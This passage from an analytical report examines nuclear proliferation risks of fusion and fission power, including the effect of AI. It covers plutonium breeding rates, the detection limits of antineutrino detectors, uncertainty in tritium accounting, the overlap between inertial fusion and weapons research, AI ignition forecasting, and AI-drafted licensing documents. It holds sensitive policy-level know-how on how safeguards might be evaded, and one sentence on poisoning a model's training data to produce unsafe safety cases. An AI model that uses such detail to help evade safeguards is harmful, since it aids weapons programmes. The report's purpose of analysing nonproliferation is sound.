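**Visibility.** The sources cited here agree that a secret fusion plant would be easy to see. Tritium leaks are less certain evidence. Hua and colleagues cite measurements at the Princeton laboratory, where the highest tritium level in on-site surface water roughly tripled between 1995 and 1997, while the lab's tokamak was burning tritium. But the highest reading in their table is from 2008, the year with the smallest recorded release into the air. The samples show that small amounts of tritium can be measured, but they don't show that a reading can be used to tell what a plant is doing at the time.

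Hua and colleagues overstate their case on hidden production. They stress that a plant would need around 500 tonnes of fertile material, which would be hard to overlook, but that figure is for the fastest possible production in a breakout. Glaser and Goldston's case of hidden production needs less than 1% of that amount.

Finding uranium in a fusion plant should be simple for anyone allowed to take a sample. Hua and colleagues propose that regulators require radiation monitors as a condition of a plant's licence. This would work well against a thief or a dishonest company, but would do little against a cheating government, because the government enforces the licence. International inspectors would solve that problem, but the IAEA had never applied safeguards to a fusion reactor when Glaser and Goldston wrote.

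Some fusion plants may also have a legitimate reason to hold nuclear material. *Scalable production of nuclear battery alpha emitters using fusion neutrons* (2026) describes blankets that would make radioactive material for long-lasting batteries, along with some fissile material. The IAEA can apply full safeguards to such a plant because its owner would declare the material. Inspectors would then have a harder job, because they would have to measure how much nuclear material the plant held instead of checking that it held none.

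Ball and colleagues are less reassuring than either of the other groups about how quickly a fusion plant could make weapons material. Three of the four authors worked at the fusion centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and they studied ARC, a compact type of tokamak developed at MIT, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate its dangers. They found that a 500-megawatt plant could make 8 kilograms of plutonium or uranium-233 in less than six months, and in some cases in one or two months. They count from when the plant is running with the fertile material already in the blanket, while Glaser and Goldston include the time to prepare. Neither estimate includes all the work of turning the product into a weapon.

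Smaller plants would produce weapons material more slowly. *Yinsen* (2026), a design study for a 185-megawatt fusion reactor for ships and remote sites, estimates production of at most 1.4 to 3.7 kilograms a year at full power, depending on the material. By this estimate, which is the designers' own, producing a significant quantity would take more than two years.

Ball and colleagues doubt that governments could respond within a few months. The IAEA began investigating Iran's nuclear programme in 2002, but the UN Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. Iran is an imperfect comparison, because much of the delay came from disputes about what the country had done, and there would be little to dispute if a country expelled inspectors. But North Korea left the NPT openly in 2003 and still built weapons.

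They also warn that bombing a working fusion plant could release a lot of radioactivity. Glaser and Goldston's plan to disable the outlying equipment avoids most of this danger, but it still requires a government willing to attack another country's power station. The state that was attacked could then repair a power supply or a cooling tower. Inspectors could also lose access after an attack, as happened in Iran in 2025.

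Under export controls, a government decides only once whether to sell a plant, but the plant may run for 50 years. Ball and colleagues point out that in the 1970s the United States was keen to export nuclear technology to Iran. They also doubt that a country would spend billions on a power station that could not make enough of its own tritium, because the country would depend permanently on its supplier. By the same reasoning, a buyer would probably object to a foreign-controlled off-switch.

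The best argument for not worrying much about fusion is that there are easier ways to make weapons material. According to Glaser and Goldston, a basic centrifuge plant that makes one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium a year needs less than 500 kilowatts and a site about 75 metres square. Their compact fusion device would use more than 180 times as much electricity per significant quantity. A state that already runs a reprocessing plant has an even easier route.

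However, Ball and colleagues cite an estimate that, of 32 countries that have considered building nuclear weapons, about 70% drew up plans to use their civilian nuclear power industry. If a country had fusion plants and no fission plants, its fusion plants would be the obvious source of weapons material to consider. The risk is small today but could therefore grow as fusion spreads. Glaser and Goldston's condition that inspectors have access seems right.

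### Antineutrino detectors

Breeding plutonium in a fusion plant also splits some of the added uranium. As the fragments decay, they emit antineutrinos, particles that pass through almost anything, including metres of concrete. In *Detectability of Covert Fissile Material Production in Nuclear Fusion Reactors*, Glaser, Goldston and Huber (2025) used simulations to test whether a detector outside the reactor could reveal hidden production by picking up these antineutrinos. The study was published in *Physical Review Applied* in 2026 and partly funded by the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons and also works against proliferation.

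One study modelled a plant with 1,500 megawatts of fusion power and two kinds of blanket, one of molten salt and one of lead and lithium. In the scenario, the operator makes 8 to 10 kilograms of plutonium in a month, and a detector containing one tonne of plastic stands 25 metres away. Occasionally an antineutrino hits a proton in the plastic and produces a neutron and a positron, the positively charged counterpart of the electron. These give two signals close together, which helps to separate real events from stray radiation. The reaction needs an antineutrino of at least 1.8 million electronvolts, so the detector misses most of the radioactive decays in the plant's own steel and tungsten.

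After 30 days, the signal from plutonium production stood well above the background for both blankets. Slower production is harder to find. The table gives the most plutonium an operator could have made if the detector had seen no sign of fission:

| Observation time | Lead-lithium blanket | Molten-salt blanket |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.9 kg | 2.4 kg |
| 180 days | 2.6 kg | 6.9 kg |
| 360 days | 3.7 kg | 9.9 kg |
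| 1,800 days | 8.5 kg | 22.5 kg |

The limits rise because of how errors average out. Over a time *t*, the smallest detectable production rate falls in proportion to 1/√*t*. The total an operator could make undetected is that rate multiplied by *t*, so it grows in proportion to √*t*. If inspectors watch for four times as long, they can detect a rate half as large, but the total they might miss doubles. The detector alone can rule out the production of 8 kilograms over at most 237 days with molten salt and 1,609 days with lead-lithium. Inspectors would need another check, such as sampling the coolant, within that time.

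In Physics World's *Antineutrino detectors could spot signs that a fusion reactor is producing weapons-grade plutonium* (2026), Huber says that nobody can shield or fake the antineutrino signal, and that inspectors would not need to enter the reactor building. The team's calculations suggest that an existing mobile detector, MiniCHANDLER, is sensitive enough. A government could still switch off a detector on its own territory, but that would itself be a warning, like a broken seal.

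So far the result rests entirely on simulation. Nobody has measured the antineutrinos from uranium split by 14-million-electronvolt neutrons, so the team calculated them. The 2025 version of the study gives the detection probability used for its limits as 95% in one place and 99% in another. Thorium would give a weaker signal than uranium, and the team has not yet studied it in detail.

### Counting tritium

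Tritium presents a different problem, because the plant is supposed to contain it. Each fusion reaction releases 2.82 × 10⁻¹² joules and uses one tritium nucleus, which weighs 5.01 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms. There are about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year. A plant with 1 gigawatt of fusion power, or 10⁹ joules a second, therefore burns

10⁹ ÷ (2.82 × 10⁻¹²) × (5.01 × 10⁻²⁷) × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 56 kilograms of tritium a year

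A plant delivering 1 gigawatt of electricity would need to produce nearly three times as much fusion power, because it loses energy in making electricity. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026) puts such a plant's tritium use at about 160 kilograms a year.

Nobody has experience handling civilian tritium on this scale. The 1-gigawatt plant would burn about 150 grams a day, while Canadian-type heavy-water reactors, the main civilian source, produce roughly 2 kilograms a year. *Science of Nuclear Fusion* lists 90 grams at JET, a large British tokamak.

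If the operator could measure the 56 kilograms only to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 560 grams a year, more than a quarter of the Canadian-type supply. Hua and colleagues quote the US Department of Energy as saying the tritium reservoir in a warhead typically holds less than 20 grams. A 1% error could therefore conceal enough tritium for at least 28 warheads.

The 1% is only an illustration, and real accounting could be better or worse. Tritium is hard to count because it decays by about 5.5% a year and soaks into the machine. Only a small part of what enters the plasma burns on each pass, so far more circulates than the plant consumes. *Multiscale Assessment of Tritium Behavior in Preliminary Fusion Pilot Plant Design* (Yang, 2026) models how tritium spreads through the parts facing the plasma and gets trapped there. Operators want this information regardless of safeguards, because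 they cannot burn trapped tritium as fuel.

Ball and colleagues note that fusion plants will probably have little tritium to spare, so an operator who diverted a lot of it might be unable to keep the plant running. This would expose a loss of kilograms, but it might not expose a loss of 20 grams, which is less than 0.04% of what the 1-gigawatt plant burns in a year. Glaser and Goldston also expect that a large plant could keep 5 to 10 kilograms of tritium in storage to start up future plants.

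How much diverting tritium would matter depends on who did it. Hua and colleagues argue that tritium only helps states that already have nuclear weapons, because a bomb still needs fissile material, and that any state making plutonium in a reactor can easily make tritium there too. This is mostly right, but it leaves out two things. Ball and colleagues explain that tritium can reduce the amount or quality of fissile material a weapon needs, so a new nuclear state might make more weapons from a small stock. And a state that relied on enriched uranium might have no reactor suitable for making tritium, in which case a fusion plant would give it a source.

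### Enriched lithium

The lithium in the blanket raises a similar concern. Natural lithium is about 7.5% lithium-6, the isotope that makes tritium most readily. Many blanket designs need lithium enriched to between 30% and 90% lithium-6. Thermonuclear weapons also use enriched lithium to make tritium, which forms inside the weapon as it explodes.

Ward, Pearson and colleagues (2026), in *Lithium enrichment threatens to curb fusion deployment*, estimate that a demonstration plant would need about 50 tonnes of lithium-6 and a commercial plant about 100 tonnes, including spare blankets. Pearson co-founded Kyoto Fusioneering, which develops fusion blankets. The 100 tonnes for a commercial plant is about as much as the main American enrichment plant produced for the weapons programme between 1953 and 1963. A commercial plant would consume only about 100 kilograms a year, so nearly all the lithium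 would stay on the site for years. Inspectors would mainly check a large stock, which is easier than following a fast flow.

Export controls cover all lithium enriched above the natural level. Ward and colleagues suggest defining a "fusion grade", enriched well below what weapons need, that companies could trade more freely. Inspectors already use enrichment to distinguish civilian from military uranium. But nobody has settled on a limit for lithium, and 20% would rule out many blanket designs that 60% would allow. Ward and colleagues would prefer blankets that use natural lithium, if these can produce enough tritium.

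Using less lithium-6 may conflict with preventing plutonium production, because lithium-6 absorbs neutrons that uranium would otherwise capture. In Ball and colleagues' simulations of a molten-salt plant, raising the lithium-6 content from the natural level to 90% slowed plutonium production about tenfold. They therefore recommend enriched lithium as a protection against proliferation, while Ward and colleagues want less of it, partly for the same purpose. For a country without nuclear weapons, slowing plutonium production seems more important, because lithium-6 is useless in a weapon without a fission bomb to set it off. However, enrichment is not a reliable barrier in every design. Glaser and Goldston's lead-lithium plant used 90% lithium-6 and could still make plutonium quickly.

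### What AI changes

AI would give little help to a state trying to misuse a fusion plant. Established simulation software can already calculate how much plutonium a blanket could make, as the studies above show. The larger obstacles are obtaining the uranium, modifying the plant and separating the plutonium, either undetected or before other governments react.

AI's larger effect would be on how soon fusion plants appear. Ward and colleagues suppose that ten commercial plants could be running by 2050, with the number growing tenfold every decade after that. If AI brought this schedule forward by five years, there would be about 32 plants in 2050 instead of ten, and about three times the original projection in each later year while that growth continued. Competition adds to the pressure to move quickly. Lashanlo says the United States and China both treat leadership in fusion as a strategic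 goal.

A five-year gain is only an assumption, and a shortage of enriched lithium could erase it. The only enrichment process that has worked on an industrial scale uses mercury, and supplying one plant could take more mercury than the world produces in a year. AI might help chemists find a cleaner and cheaper method. That would remove an obstacle to fusion but also make enriched lithium, a weapons ingredient, easier to produce. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that such a method might be unwelcome if fusion power did not follow.

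AI could also increase the number of countries with fusion plants. Controllers like those tested on DIII-D put some of an operator's skill into software, which a manufacturer could sell with the machine. A country with few plasma physicists might then be able to run a plant. It would probably also have fewer engineers capable of adapting the plant to make weapons material, so the risk would not rise in proportion to the number of owners.

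Fusion plants would increase the demand for inspections, though. Ball and colleagues think inspectors might have to visit them very often or monitor them continuously, as they do at reprocessing plants, and say the IAEA already lacks the resources to meet its goals at every reprocessing plant. Sampling points and space for a detector are cheap to include while a plant is still being designed. If AI shortens the design stage, governments and companies will have to agree on these features sooner.

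## How far does inertial fusion research overlap with weapons research?

Magnetic fusion plants matter for proliferation mainly because of the materials they could produce. Inertial fusion raises the further concern that research on it could spread knowledge relevant to weapons. Inertial fusion compresses a capsule of fuel, and thermonuclear weapons also compress fusion fuel, so experiments on one can teach physicists about the other. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), the main American laboratory for inertial fusion, exists largely for that reason.

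### What a capsule and a warhead have in common

NIF's lasers heat the inside of a metal cylinder about the size of a pencil eraser, filling it with X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outer layer of a small capsule inside the cylinder, and the recoil drives the rest of the capsule inward. This squeezes and heats the deuterium and tritium fuel in the middle until some of the nuclei fuse. If the reactions heat the fuel faster than it loses energy, the burn spreads and the capsule ignites. Physicists call this method indirect drive, as opposed to direct drive, in which the lasers hit the capsule itself.

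A thermonuclear weapon also uses X-rays to compress fusion fuel in a separate component, though its X-rays come from a fission bomb. The weapon releases far more energy. NIF's output rose from 3.15 megajoules in December 2022 to 8.6 megajoules in April 2025, according to Lashanlo. The higher figure is the energy in about 2 kilograms of TNT. The first thermonuclear device, tested in 1952, released about five billion times as much. Its yield was 10.4 megatons, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Does a Nuclear Fusion Breakthrough Mean for Energy Production*.

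Matter becomes extremely hot and dense in both inertial fusion experiments and nuclear weapons, and physicists need the same kinds of data to predict how it will behave. Goldston and Glaser, in *Inertial Confinement Fusion R&D and Nuclear Proliferation* (2011), list what planners of the National Ignition Facility expected to measure under conditions relevant to weapons, including the density of materials at extreme temperature and pressure, how easily X-rays pass through them, how X-rays flow, the instabilities that grow during compression, and the mixing of materials that follows. Data on mixing matter, for example, because a little material from the capsule's shell can cool the fuel enough to stop it igniting.

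### Why the stockpile programme pays for NIF

The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, but it still has to know whether its ageing warheads work. The effort to find out without exploding one, called stockpile stewardship, relies heavily on computer codes that simulate a weapon. If a part has aged or been replaced, the code must predict something that no past test measured directly. Laboratory experiments can show whether the physics in the code is right.

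NIF is useful for weapons research because its designers built it to reach energy densities similar to those in a nuclear test. Goldston and Glaser say the government built it primarily for weapons physics, and that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) kept supporting it even when its cost rose dramatically. In 2005 the agency added plans for experiments on plutonium and other weapons materials. *The Future of Ignition* (2025), an article in Livermore's magazine S&TR, lists support for the nuclear stockpile among the main benefits of ignition, along with progress towards fusion energy.

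Inertial fusion research overlaps with weapons research, and the US government has deliberately funded work that serves both. Whether the same work could help other countries with weapons research depends on how much of it they can see or repeat.

### What the United States declassified

At first the US government kept everything about inertial fusion secret. It feared that the research would reveal how thermonuclear weapons work, and some officials also worried about weapons that used lasers to ignite fusion. It then released the information in stages:

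| Date | US decision |
|---|---|
| 1964 | First secrecy rules for inertial fusion, covering the whole subject |
| August 1974 | Release of essentially all work on direct drive |
| 1979 | Release of the basic idea of compressing a separate fuel component with X-rays |
| December 1993 | Release of nearly all information on laboratory experiments |

Goldston and Glaser describe the 1979 decision, and the US National Research Council's *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013) describes the others. The 1993 release followed a review that the Secretary of Energy had requested in 1990 to remove needless obstacles to energy research. Parts of some computer codes, certain capsule designs and details of some historical experiments remained secret.

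American secrecy was never as effective as the table suggests. Before 1979, inertial fusion scientists around the world, including some in countries without nuclear weapons, knew about X-ray compression and its relevance to bombs. In the 1980s and early 1990s, researchers abroad published detailed results that the United States still treated as secret.

The National Research Council expected physics knowledge to keep spreading until research on indirect drive added little to what was already public. It thought the remaining secrets would then be the computer codes, especially those that weapons scientists had checked against nuclear tests. An AI surrogate model trained on a secret code could reveal some of what the code contains, even if nobody leaked the code itself.

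### Could inertial fusion help a country build better weapons?

Goldston and Glaser worried that inertial fusion research could help a country that already has a few crude weapons develop warheads that are lighter, more powerful and small enough for a long-range missile. They had North Korea particularly in mind. They were not worried about a country's first bomb, since inertial fusion research supplies no fissile material.

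The US Department of Energy reviewed the proliferation risk in 1995, before the National Ignition Facility (NIF) existed. It concluded that without data from nuclear tests, inertial fusion data or unclassified NIF data would be of "very limited utility to proliferators". Goldston and Glaser thought this left two gaps.

The review considered only one laboratory, under American control, and so left out a risk to secret data. If many countries pursue inertial fusion for energy, some could independently produce data that the United States keeps secret, and they might not protect it. France published detailed papers on separating plutonium in the 1950s, and centrifuge designs leaked from the Netherlands and Germany in the 1970s and 1980s.

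The other gap is that some countries do test nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan did in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006 and 2009. Goldston and Glaser suggested that a country with good fusion data and cheap modern computers might need only a few tests to develop an advanced warhead. Such computers were already 100,000 times more powerful than the ones American weapons scientists had in 1970.

A thermonuclear weapon needs a fission bomb to set it off, so inertial fusion is not a route to a first weapon. Goldston and Glaser had already accepted that a fission bomb is needed, since the countries they worried about would have fissile material. This requirement does not settle whether inertial fusion could help improve a later weapon.

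The National Research Council distinguished information about physics from information about weapon design. A country that has never exploded a thermonuclear weapon lacks practical engineering knowledge that a fusion laboratory cannot supply. The council still judged research laboratories a greater concern than power plants, because a laboratory can vary its experiments and has instruments for studying the physics, while a power plant repeats one optimised process and measures what its operators need. Overall, it said the risks of fusion power plants are "real but are likely to be controllable".

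Large laser facilities are also rare and expensive. In 2013 the council listed one broadly similar to NIF, under construction in France, and said Russia had nothing comparable. But this barrier should weaken if fusion succeeds commercially, because companies would have an incentive to make the equipment cheaper.

France has tried to separate energy research from weapons research. Its atomic energy commission said in 2010 that it would study only direct drive for fusion power, because indirect drive is closer to weapons physics. The National Research Council agreed that direct drive raises fewer concerns. But Goldston and Glaser noted that a laser built for direct drive can also fire at capsules designed for indirect drive. A rule restricting the type of capsule therefore works only if someone checks which capsules are used.

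Goldston and Glaser said they could not estimate how large the risk was, and asked for an open review by weapons designers, intelligence officials and outside scientists. The National Research Council's study partly met that request. It includes a judgement of the risk but does not measure it, and it was published before AI had much of a role in the field.

### Forecasting ignition

Livermore has published two main uses of AI in inertial fusion. The earlier one is predicting the results of experiments, which is valuable because NIF makes only a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year, according to Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*.

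Simulations alone tend to miss the small flaws that make supposedly identical shots behave differently. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* describes how the team accounted for these flaws before the December 2022 shot. They compared repeats of a record August 2021 experiment, which had released 1.35 megajoules, with large sets of simulations to estimate how capsule flaws and uneven implosions reduce the energy released. Then they applied the same range of flaws to the new design, which human experts had produced. Neural networks trained on simulations and adjusted to real experiments helped turn the results into a probability for each possible outcome.

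The forecast gave the new design a 50.2% chance of ignition, compared with 17.3% for the 2021 design. The team expected two to three times the 2021 energy, and the shot produced 2.3 times as much.

Livermore's researchers have given other figures for the chance of ignition. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) put it at 48%. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) put it at more than 70%, which Gizmodo reports as 74%. One success cannot settle which forecast was best. A 74% forecast gave ignition only about one and a half times the probability that a 50% forecast did, so it would take many more shots to distinguish a good model from one that always forecasts 50%. The forecast of the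 energy released is better evidence, but it is also a single case.

The model would be hard for another country to reproduce because it depends on hundreds of thousands of simulations and on measurements from NIF experiments. A country without a laboratory like NIF could copy the statistical method but would have no comparable experimental data to correct its simulations.

### AI agents that propose capsules

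The later project lets AI agents choose designs. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Sterbentz and colleagues, 2025) describes MADA, a system in which a planning agent passes a researcher's plain-English request to other agents. One proposes designs, another prepares the input for Livermore's simulation code, and a third runs the simulations on a supercomputer. The team gave each agent a limited set of tools because they found this more reliable than letting the agents write arbitrary code.

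In the main demonstration, the team trained a surrogate model on about 3,000 simulations. An agent then tried 20 designs, used pictures of the surrogate's predictions to reason about which designs had done well, and chose 20 more. It searched widely in early rounds and later concentrated on the most promising designs. By the ninth round, all 20 designs passed the ignition threshold in the model.

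This is a working example of AI doing part of a capsule designer's job, but the result is modest. Nobody built or fired the capsules. The surrogate learned from one-dimensional simulations, which treat the capsule as perfectly round and leave out the unevenness that often spoils real shots. Shachar and colleagues say a traditional optimisation method would also have succeeded on this problem. They see the agent's advantage as flexibility, since it can explain its choices, talk to experts and take in new findings.

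The saving in labour could be larger. Setting up and launching simulations by hand can take days or weeks, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *AI speeds up fusion target design*. Jon Belof, who leads the project, says agents might let designers pursue hundreds or thousands of ideas at once instead of three or four. NIF could still test only a handful of them.

MADA's connection to weapons work is public. NNSA's simulation programme funds it, the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories take part, and Nuclear Engineering International names weapons certification as a possible later use. One demonstration used an open-source language model that Livermore had trained further on internal documents about its code. Other countries could download a similar model, but they would lack the code, the documents, the supercomputer and NIF.

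### A private facility in New Mexico

Experiments may soon become less scarce in the United States. On 25 August 2026 the start-up Pacific Fusion broke ground in Albuquerque on a machine for both energy research and weapons research. The machine will use pulsed power, storing electrical energy and releasing it in a very short burst to compress the fuel. Pacific Fusion (2026) says it will release more than 100 megajoules in a burst, about 12 times NIF's April 2025 result. The company wants the machine to produce more fusion energy by 2030 than it stores at the start, according to World Nuclear News' *Pacific Fusion breaks ground on New Mexico facility*.

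Heather Somerville of The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that the facility is meant to expose weapons parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast. Her article, which the campaigning website nuclear-news reposted as *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), says such tests help check new warhead designs as well as old ones. It also puts the machine's fusion power at more than 1,000 times that of the government's existing one. The existing machine is probably Sandia's Z machine, an older pulsed-power device, since the increase over NIF is far smaller.

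NNSA (2026) signed a memorandum with the company on the day of the ceremony, but any specific project or funding still needs a separate agreement. The New Mexico Economic Development Department's *Pacific Fusion breaks ground on research & manufacturing campus in Albuquerque* puts the cost of the campus at $1 billion and states that it "will not operate as a power plant".

Even so, the project weakens the argument that such facilities will stay rare. A three-year-old company is building a machine that only a government would have attempted a generation ago, and it hopes to sell the technology widely for power. The National Research Council observed that laboratories doing both military and scientific work are also harder to put under international safeguards than commercial power plants. That makes little difference in the United States, which already has nuclear weapons, but it would matter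 more if a country without them built a similar machine.

The law is less clear for pulsed power than for lasers. At an NPT conference in 1975, the United States declared that contained explosions of tiny fuel pellets, set off by lasers or particle beams, do not count as nuclear explosive devices under the treaty, and nobody objected. The National Research Council noted in 2013 that the legal status of pulsed-power experiments remained unclear.

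### Could AI make a pure-fusion weapon possible?

A pure-fusion weapon would ignite its fuel without a fission bomb. If one could be made, a country would no longer need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and most of the present inspection system would cover the wrong materials. Allison and Herzog suggest that AI could help established nuclear powers build one, but they make the claim in a single sentence and offer no evidence.

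Research on pure-fusion weapons has so far had little success. In 1998 the US Department of Energy stated that the country had no such weapon, was not developing one, and had found "no credible design" through its research. The Soviet approach that went furthest, which used explosives to compress a magnetised fuel, also remained very far from ignition.

The main difficulty in turning inertial fusion into a weapon is the machine that compresses the fuel. Pacific Fusion's design links 156 modules, each the size of a shipping container, to produce a burst of about 100 megajoules. That is the energy of about 24 kilograms of TNT, and many ordinary aircraft bombs contain more explosive. A one-kiloton explosion, which is small for a nuclear weapon, would release about 42,000 times as much energy. A weapon would have to produce far more energy than Pacific Fusion's design, from equipment that fits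 on a missile or an aircraft.

AI can search for capsules that need less energy to ignite, and it may help engineers build smaller lasers or power supplies. Nothing Livermore has published suggests savings close to what a weapon would require. In 2013 the National Research Council did not consider a laser-driven weapon "a credible and immediate concern", though it thought advances in laser technology might change this in the distant future. That judgement still seems right. A dramatic fall in the size of the driver, in hardware as well as in simulations, would be the warning sign.

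### Who gains most

Established nuclear powers gain the most, because AI adds to the nuclear test data, secret codes and large laboratories they already have, and they have finished warheads to improve. The United States has published the most about its work, but China is investing heavily. Lashanlo cites reports that China is building a laser facility 50% larger than NIF. An opinion article, The Wall Street Journal's *China May Grab a Lead in the Race for Military Fusion* (2026), puts inertial fusion investment at Chinese weapons laboratories at close to $10 billion. Heinrichs, Creedon and Remler, writing for the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, argue that China wants these facilities to improve its weapons simulations. They also argue for more American spending, which gives them a reason to stress the threat, but the United States built NIF for the same purpose.

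Countries with a few tested weapons, such as North Korea, are the hardest case. They have fissile material, some test data and a strong reason to want lighter warheads. Published fusion physics, cheap computing and AI agents could help them learn more from each test, much as Goldston and Glaser feared. How much these would help is unknown, and would depend on whether the countries could obtain good codes and experimental data from elsewhere.

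A country seeking its first bomb gains very little from a better understanding of how a fusion capsule implodes, because that knowledge does not help it produce fissile material.

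## Does AI in fission energy make weapons material easier to get?

The material for a first bomb comes from enrichment or reprocessing, which are also used to make or recycle fuel for ordinary power reactors. AI could directly help a state get that material by making its engineers better at enriching uranium, reprocessing used fuel or modelling reactors. It could also help indirectly if countries build more reactors and fuel plants, or build them in a hurry. AI adds to the pressure to build because data centres use a great deal of electricity.

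### AI in enrichment and reprocessing

Researchers have published little on whether AI could directly make weapons material easier to get. *AI and atoms* (He and Degtyarev, 2023) examines how other industries use AI and considers what would carry over to enrichment and reprocessing plants.

| Use of AI | Example from another industry | Use in making nuclear material |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting faults early | Failing pumps | Possible if engineers have data from the machines |
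| Optimising machines and processes | Design of computer chips | A 2002 study optimised one part of a uranium centrifuge |
| Discovering new methods | Prediction of protein structures | At an early stage |

The 2002 study shows that engineers could use AI to improve an enrichment machine long before today's models existed. Most of the other nuclear uses are forecasts, and none of the work discussed here shows a state getting weapons material sooner because of AI. The survey is three years old, and AI has become far better at science since then, so its description of automated discovery as being at an early stage may be out of date.

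He and Degtyarev say that a model that tunes centrifuges has to learn from the records of working centrifuges. A state with years of such records already has an enrichment plant, so AI would help an established enricher more than a beginner, unless the beginner obtained another country's data. For this reason they want export controls to cover training data and computing infrastructure rather than algorithms, which anyone can download.

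Better software also doesn't remove the need for physical equipment. If AI raised an enrichment plant's output by 10%, a plant that used to need 12 months to produce a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium would need about 11. Other governments would lose a month of warning, which matters, but the state would still have to build the plant, and export controls cover its most important parts.

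The state would also need at least 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium to obtain the uranium-235 in one significant quantity, and more in practice because enrichment plants don't extract all the uranium-235. For plutonium, a state would still need used reactor fuel and a reprocessing plant.

Electricity needs and visibility are weaker limits on small centrifuge plants. According to Glaser and Goldston's figures, such a plant needs little power or space, and these plants were already hard to detect before any use of AI.

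A new way of separating isotopes could add much more to proliferation risk than a better centrifuge. He and Degtyarev expect AI to speed up research on such methods, and a method that needed simpler equipment would weaken the barrier that has stopped many weapons programmes. The speed-up is still a prediction, and engineers would have to build the equipment for any new method and make it work with uranium.

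AI is further along in reactor modelling. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) lists research on designing reactor cores, predicting how materials behave under radiation, planning maintenance, and running reactors with few or no operators. A model that predicts how fuel changes inside a reactor can also predict how much plutonium the fuel contains. But conventional codes have done this for decades, and inspectors can use the same predictions to check what an operator declares.

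### Reactors for data centres

Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) wrote *Fission for Algorithms* for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The report cites a forecast that data centres' demand for power will grow by 160% by 2030. It says AI companies have requested 5 to 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028, while a large reactor produces about one gigawatt. Google has agreed to buy power from the reactor developer Kairos Power, and Microsoft from the nuclear operator Constellation Energy. Amazon has signed a memorandum with the developer X-energy and a Korean utility.

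AI is only one reason for the expansion. Verma and Williams note that more than 30 countries have committed to tripling nuclear capacity by 2050, and describe low-carbon energy as a major motive. The world has over 400 working reactors and more than 60 under construction.

More reactors do not automatically make weapons material easier to get, because the plutonium stays in the used fuel until someone reprocesses it. Inspectors face a bigger difficulty at the plants that make the fuel. The IAEA expects enrichment plants to have an uncertainty of 0.2%. For a plant that handled 37.5 tonnes of uranium-235 a year, that would be 75 kilograms, which is one significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. If the plant tripled in size to supply three times as many reactors, the uncertainty would grow to three significant quantities.

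The type of fuel matters too. Several of the small reactors that technology companies or their executives have backed, including designs from Kairos, X-energy and the start-up Oklo, would use uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%. This is below the IAEA's threshold for highly enriched uranium, but it takes less work to bring to weapon grade than less enriched fuel. A significant quantity is also contained in less material, about 380 kilograms of uranium at 19.75% enrichment compared with 1,500 kilograms at 5%.

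Smaller reactors would also give inspectors more places to visit. Oklo's design has grown from 1.5 to 15 megawatts, according to Guerra and Khlaaf, and the company may enlarge it again. Supplying 5 gigawatts would take more than 300 reactors of 15 megawatts each, though many would probably share sites, which would reduce the extra work. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, notes that technology companies are also making deals with start-ups and new developers in an industry once dominated by utilities and a few established suppliers. Some of these newcomers will have little experience of safeguards.

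### The argument against AI-written safety documents

Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the rush to build reactors weakens safety, security and safeguards. They object first to US executive orders from May 2025. One gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US civilian nuclear regulator, at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor of any type. It also told the NRC to reconsider its basic model of radiation risk, which assumes that no dose is entirely safe. Another order set a target of ten new large reactors under construction by 2030. A separate pilot programme lets the Department of Energy authorise some reactors without an NRC licence. Guerra and Khlaaf think these measures make the NRC less independent and press it to approve designs before companies have shown them to be safe.

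Companies are turning to AI partly to meet such timetables. Guerra and Khlaaf's examples include Microsoft, which offers a tool for drafting permit documents, and Lloyd's Register, a shipping-safety company working with Microsoft on licences for nuclear-powered ships. Westinghouse, a large reactor supplier, has trained a model called bertha on its own nuclear data.

Their main objection is that a company that has a model write its licence application may not gain the understanding that comes from writing it. The work forces the company to figure out what could go wrong at its plant and how it would respond. Reviewers also tend to trust what a computer produces, so they may miss a wrong number in a fluent draft. In one Microsoft demonstration, the user asks a model to explain an image from a licence renewal application. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that anyone who needed that explanation would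 not be qualified to work on the application.

They warn that attackers could corrupt a model's training data so that the model produces a convincing safety case for an unsafe plant. They also worry that nuclear secrets could leak. Microsoft has said that its approach needs "real-time and project specific data" as well as old licensing documents. A nuclear company that supplied such data would be trusting an AI provider with little experience of protecting nuclear secrets, and a model trained on the data might reveal parts of it to other users.

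Leaked secrets are a greater concern for enrichment and reprocessing plants than for reactors, because the detailed design of such a plant would be much more useful to a weapons programme. Guerra and Khlaaf call the knowledge needed for power plants and for weapons "analogous", but a reactor's safety analysis mostly concerns cooling, shielding and accidents, so stealing it would bring no one closer to having fissile material. Preventing leaks of plant designs would still be a job for export controls and secrecy law, because IAEA inspectors check nuclear material, not what companies give to AI providers.

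Some of their evidence on accuracy is also out of date. They cite a test in which GPT-4o and Claude answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, and a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. Companies have since replaced the models used in both. But the objection about understanding does not depend on error rates, and it may grow stronger as models improve, because reviewers will find fewer mistakes and have less reason to read closely.

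### Two trials of AI-assisted licensing

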